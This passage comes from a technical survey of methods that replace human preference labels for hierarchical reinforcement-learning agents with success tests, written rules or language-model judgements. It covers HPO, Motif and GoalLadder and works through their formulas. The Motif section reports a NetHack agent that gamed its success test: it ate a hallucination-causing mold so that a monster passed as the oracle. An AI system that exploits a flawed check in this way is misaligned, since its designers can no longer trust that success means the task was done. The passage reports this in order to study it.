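Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Preference Optimization*, keep PIPER's way of generating labels but drop the preference model. Their method, HPO, uses *direct preference optimization*, a technique from language-model training that adjusts the policy itself until it makes the preferred choices more often. The score of a series is the sum, over its choices, of

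β × log π(g) + λ × V(s, g)

where π(g) is the probability that the high-level policy gives to sub-goal g, and β and λ are weights. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the two scores into the probability of the label.

Suppose each series has one choice, β is 1 and λ is 0. If the policy gives the preferred sub-goal a probability of 60% and the other one 20%, the formula gives the label a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Training then raises the 60% and lowers the 20%.

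The researchers intend the second term to favour sub-goals within reach, but the printed formula does the opposite. Suppose λ is 1, the preferred sub-goal is hard to reach, with a value of 0.2, and the other is easy, with a value of 0.9. The second term lowers the predicted probability from 0.75 to 0.60. Training pushes harder when the prediction is worse, so it pushes the policy more strongly towards the sub-goal that the agent can rarely reach. Swapping the values raises the prediction to 0.86 and makes the push about a third as strong. A minus sign before the second term would fix this. The agent did worse without the term, so the researchers' code may differ from the formula.

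The researchers tested HPO on four of PIPER's tasks, leaving out the hollow-block task, and report improvements of up to 35% over other methods. Two of those methods beat HPO in the maze. The researchers also measured the distance between the sub-goals the agent chose and the states it reached. After training, this distance was much smaller than for an ordinary two-level agent. Their main comparison does not include PIPER, so it does not show whether dropping the preference model helps.

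### Success labels and the broken vase

Anyone with the agent's records and the success test could calculate every label that PIPER and HPO use. The labels speed up learning by turning a rare reward into frequent comparisons, but they contain no information about what people want beyond the goal someone already specified by writing the success test.

Replacement labels can also make the agent worse in ways the test does not measure. In the vase example, if an attempt lasts 20 steps and the robot picks a sub-goal every 4 steps, the 8-step route that breaks the vase scores −1 and the careful 12-step route scores −2. Every replacement label therefore favours breaking the vase, whereas people's sub-goal labels were neutral about it.

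Singh and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer routes on which the robot does not hit walls. They suggest adding a reward for safety, but the designer would again have to foresee each kind of damage.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, do write such rules, for a robot that moves through crowds. Their program labels pairs of trajectory segments in a fixed order:

- If the robot hits a pedestrian in only one segment, the other segment wins, with a label of 0.9 to 0.1.
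- Otherwise, the segment with more progress towards the goal wins, with a label of about 0.7 to 0.3. The program shifts this label slightly in favour of the segment in which the robot spends less time dangerously close to people.

The shift is 0.1 × tanh(d), where d is the difference in risk divided by the largest difference in the data, so it never exceeds about 0.08. If the robot advances one centimetre further in the first segment but stays too close to pedestrians throughout, while in the second it always keeps a safe distance, the rule still favours the first segment by 0.62 to 0.38. Many pedestrians would probably prefer the second. Generating more labels will not correct this, because the program applies the same rule to every pair.

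Existing demonstrations can also replace a human's answers. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* trains language-model agents on ready-made pairs, such as an expert's behaviour and a weaker alternative. It compares whole attempts, single steps and the groups of actions that make up a sub-task. The rationale is that labels on whole attempts are stable but coarse, labels on single steps are precise but noisy, and labels on sub-tasks lie in between. The program chooses when to use each pair based on how complex the task is and how easy the two versions are to tell apart. This method needs no new labelling, but it relies on the expert's version being better.

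### A language model that reads game messages

None of these rules contains the background knowledge that made people so useful in Montezuma's Revenge. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) argue in *Motif* for getting this knowledge from a language model, which has learned common sense from text.

The researchers tested the idea on NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon, collects items and fights monsters. The game prints a message, such as "The door opens," on 10% to 20% of its screens. The researchers gave pairs of these messages to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which first wrote a summary of NetHack and then picked the better message or neither. They trained a preference model on the answers and used its scores as a reward for the agent. The reward for a message shrank each time it was repeated within an attempt, so the agent could gain little by opening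 and shutting the same door.

The agent has only one level, and the language model compares events rather than sub-goals. But as in a sub-goal comparison, each question is about a result, and the agent chooses the individual actions.

An agent trained on these scores alone earned more points in the game than one trained on the points themselves. An agent trained on both did better still. In tasks that gave a reward only when the agent reached the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained on the task reward, with or without a curiosity bonus, never succeeded, while Motif's agents made significant progress. Larger versions of Llama 2 led to higher success rates, so newer models might raise them further.

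The hardest task was to find a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. With both rewards, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time, but it almost never left the first level. Instead, it had learned to kill and eat a yellow mold, a monster that causes hallucinations. While hallucinating, the player sees monsters as other characters, and the game's success test accepted a monster that looked like the oracle. An agent trained on the task reward alone did not discover this trick. The language model's preferences had helped the agent survive for thousands of turns, and it used that skill to exploit this flaw. When the researchers counted only successes without hallucination, the success rate was lower, though the agent still did well.

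They then reworded the prompt without changing its meaning much, and the new agent went down into the dungeon to look for the real oracle. A prompt writer could hardly predict that such a small change would decide whether the agent cheats. The researchers also collected all the labels before training, from games played by other agents, so nobody judged the strategies the new agent came up with. Christiano and colleagues had a similar problem in Pong when they collected all the human labels at the start.

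Prompts give people some control over the agent's behaviour. When Klissarov and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to prefer agents that maximise their gold, the agent collected 106% more gold than with a prompt that gave no hints. Similar sentences led to 150% more kills and 17% more descents to lower levels. A person states the criterion once, and the model applies it to every pair.

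### Ranking goal states from pictures

Zakharov and Whiteson (2025), in *GoalLadder*, have a vision-language model compare pictures of states that the agent has reached, much as HuGE asks people to do. A person only writes a short instruction, such as to open the green drawer. On the robot tasks, training works as follows:

1. Every 500 steps, the program picks five random images from the agent's latest attempt. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compares each one with the best goal state found so far. Any image that it judges better joins a list of candidates.
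2. The model compares five pairs of candidates, and the program updates their ratings.
3. Every 5,000 steps, the program makes the candidate with the highest rating the agent's new target and cuts the list to the best ten.
4. The agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the target. To measure closeness, a network compresses each image into 16 numbers. It learns to do this from all the images that the agent sees, without any labels.

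The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If a candidate has rating e and its rival has rating e′, its expected result is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((e′ − e)/400))

After the comparison, its rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. These are the standard chess values, used here because the paper's printed values, −1 for a win and 1 for a loss, would lower the winner's rating. E is the expected result under the Bradley-Terry formula, with about 174 rating points to one unit of Bradley-Terry score.

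Repeated comparisons make the method less sensitive to mistakes. If the model picks the better of two candidates 80% of the time, their ratings settle around 241 points apart, the gap at which E is 0.8. One wrong answer then lowers the better candidate's rating by 26 points and raises the other's by as much, so their order stays the same. But if the model misreads a certain kind of picture every time, the ratings will settle in the wrong order, and more comparisons won't correct it.

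GoalLadder succeeded about 95% of the time across seven simulated tasks, five of them with a robot arm, compared with about 45% for the best competing method, RL-VLM-F. RL-VLM-F queried the same model at the same rate but trained a reward directly on its answers. The gap suggests that an unreliable labeller can be good enough if the agent doesn't depend on every answer, though each task had only three runs. In the drawer-opening task, GoalLadder even beat an agent trained on the task's hand-written reward. That agent sometimes learned to reach the drawer but not to pull the handle.

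Zakharov and Whiteson say that the model tends to make mistakes, but they do not report how often, and they did not test human labels on the same tasks. Their method also works only if a single image shows how far the task has progressed, so, like HuGE, it cannot detect a jerky ride or damage outside the picture.

### What machine labels save

GoalLadder needed about 4,500 queries to learn each robot task. PEBBLE needed about 15,000 trajectory labels, all calculated from the true reward, to reach the same performance. Much of this threefold saving could come from GoalLadder also learning from unlabelled images, rather than from comparing states.

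A person could have answered 4,500 questions in about two hours at the pace of HhP's labellers, or about five hours at the pace of HuGE's.

A model can also answer at any hour, which is probably a bigger advantage. Each GoalLadder agent took about 45 hours to train, with questions throughout. A single person would have to be available for days to do a few hours of work, unless volunteers shared it as in HuGE. Querying a model still has a cost, which Zakharov and Whiteson mention as a limit on how many tasks they could test.

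The saving would be larger for a designer who wants to train hundreds of agents or compare every pair of events in a large collection of games.

### Who decides what counts as good

Each substitute leaves some decisions to people:

| Method | What the program compares | Source of the labels | What people still provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPER and HPO | series of sub-goals | the task's success test | the test, and one demonstration in all tasks except the maze |
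| Chen and colleagues | trajectory segments | written rules | the rules and their order |
| *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* | attempts, sub-tasks and steps | ready-made pairs | expert behaviour |
| Motif | game messages | a language model | a prompt, and often a task reward |
| GoalLadder | pictures of states | a vision-language model | a short instruction |

Language and vision models can supply much of the information about how the world works that human labellers would otherwise provide. A person labelling Door Key, for example, has no special authority on whether keys open doors.

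General knowledge does not settle the choice between Ana's kitchen and Ben's workshop, however, because that choice depends on which of them owns the robot. If a model isn't given this information, its choice will probably reflect what is common in its training data. Zakharov and Whiteson warn that robots trained this way may inherit the models' biases. A written instruction can specify the room, but people often leave out preferences that seem too obvious to mention, such as keeping the vase intact.

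Comparing sub-goals also gives people a regular chance to notice that something is wrong. If a model makes all the comparisons, people may not look at the agent's choices of sub-goal until training is over. Klissarov and colleagues, in their survey of hierarchical agents, expect that understanding an agent's decisions will be important for keeping it aligned with what people want.

The mixtures these researchers tested combine machine labels with a human demonstration, a prompt or a task reward, but none had people answer some of the questions and a model answer the rest. Having people check even a small sample of the model's labels would be useful. If people disagree with about 10% of the labels, a random sample of 400 is enough to estimate that rate to within about three percentage points. At 4 seconds per label, this would take one person less than half an hour. The person could spend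 any remaining time on pairs where the model is unsure, or where the answer depends on what the owner wants.
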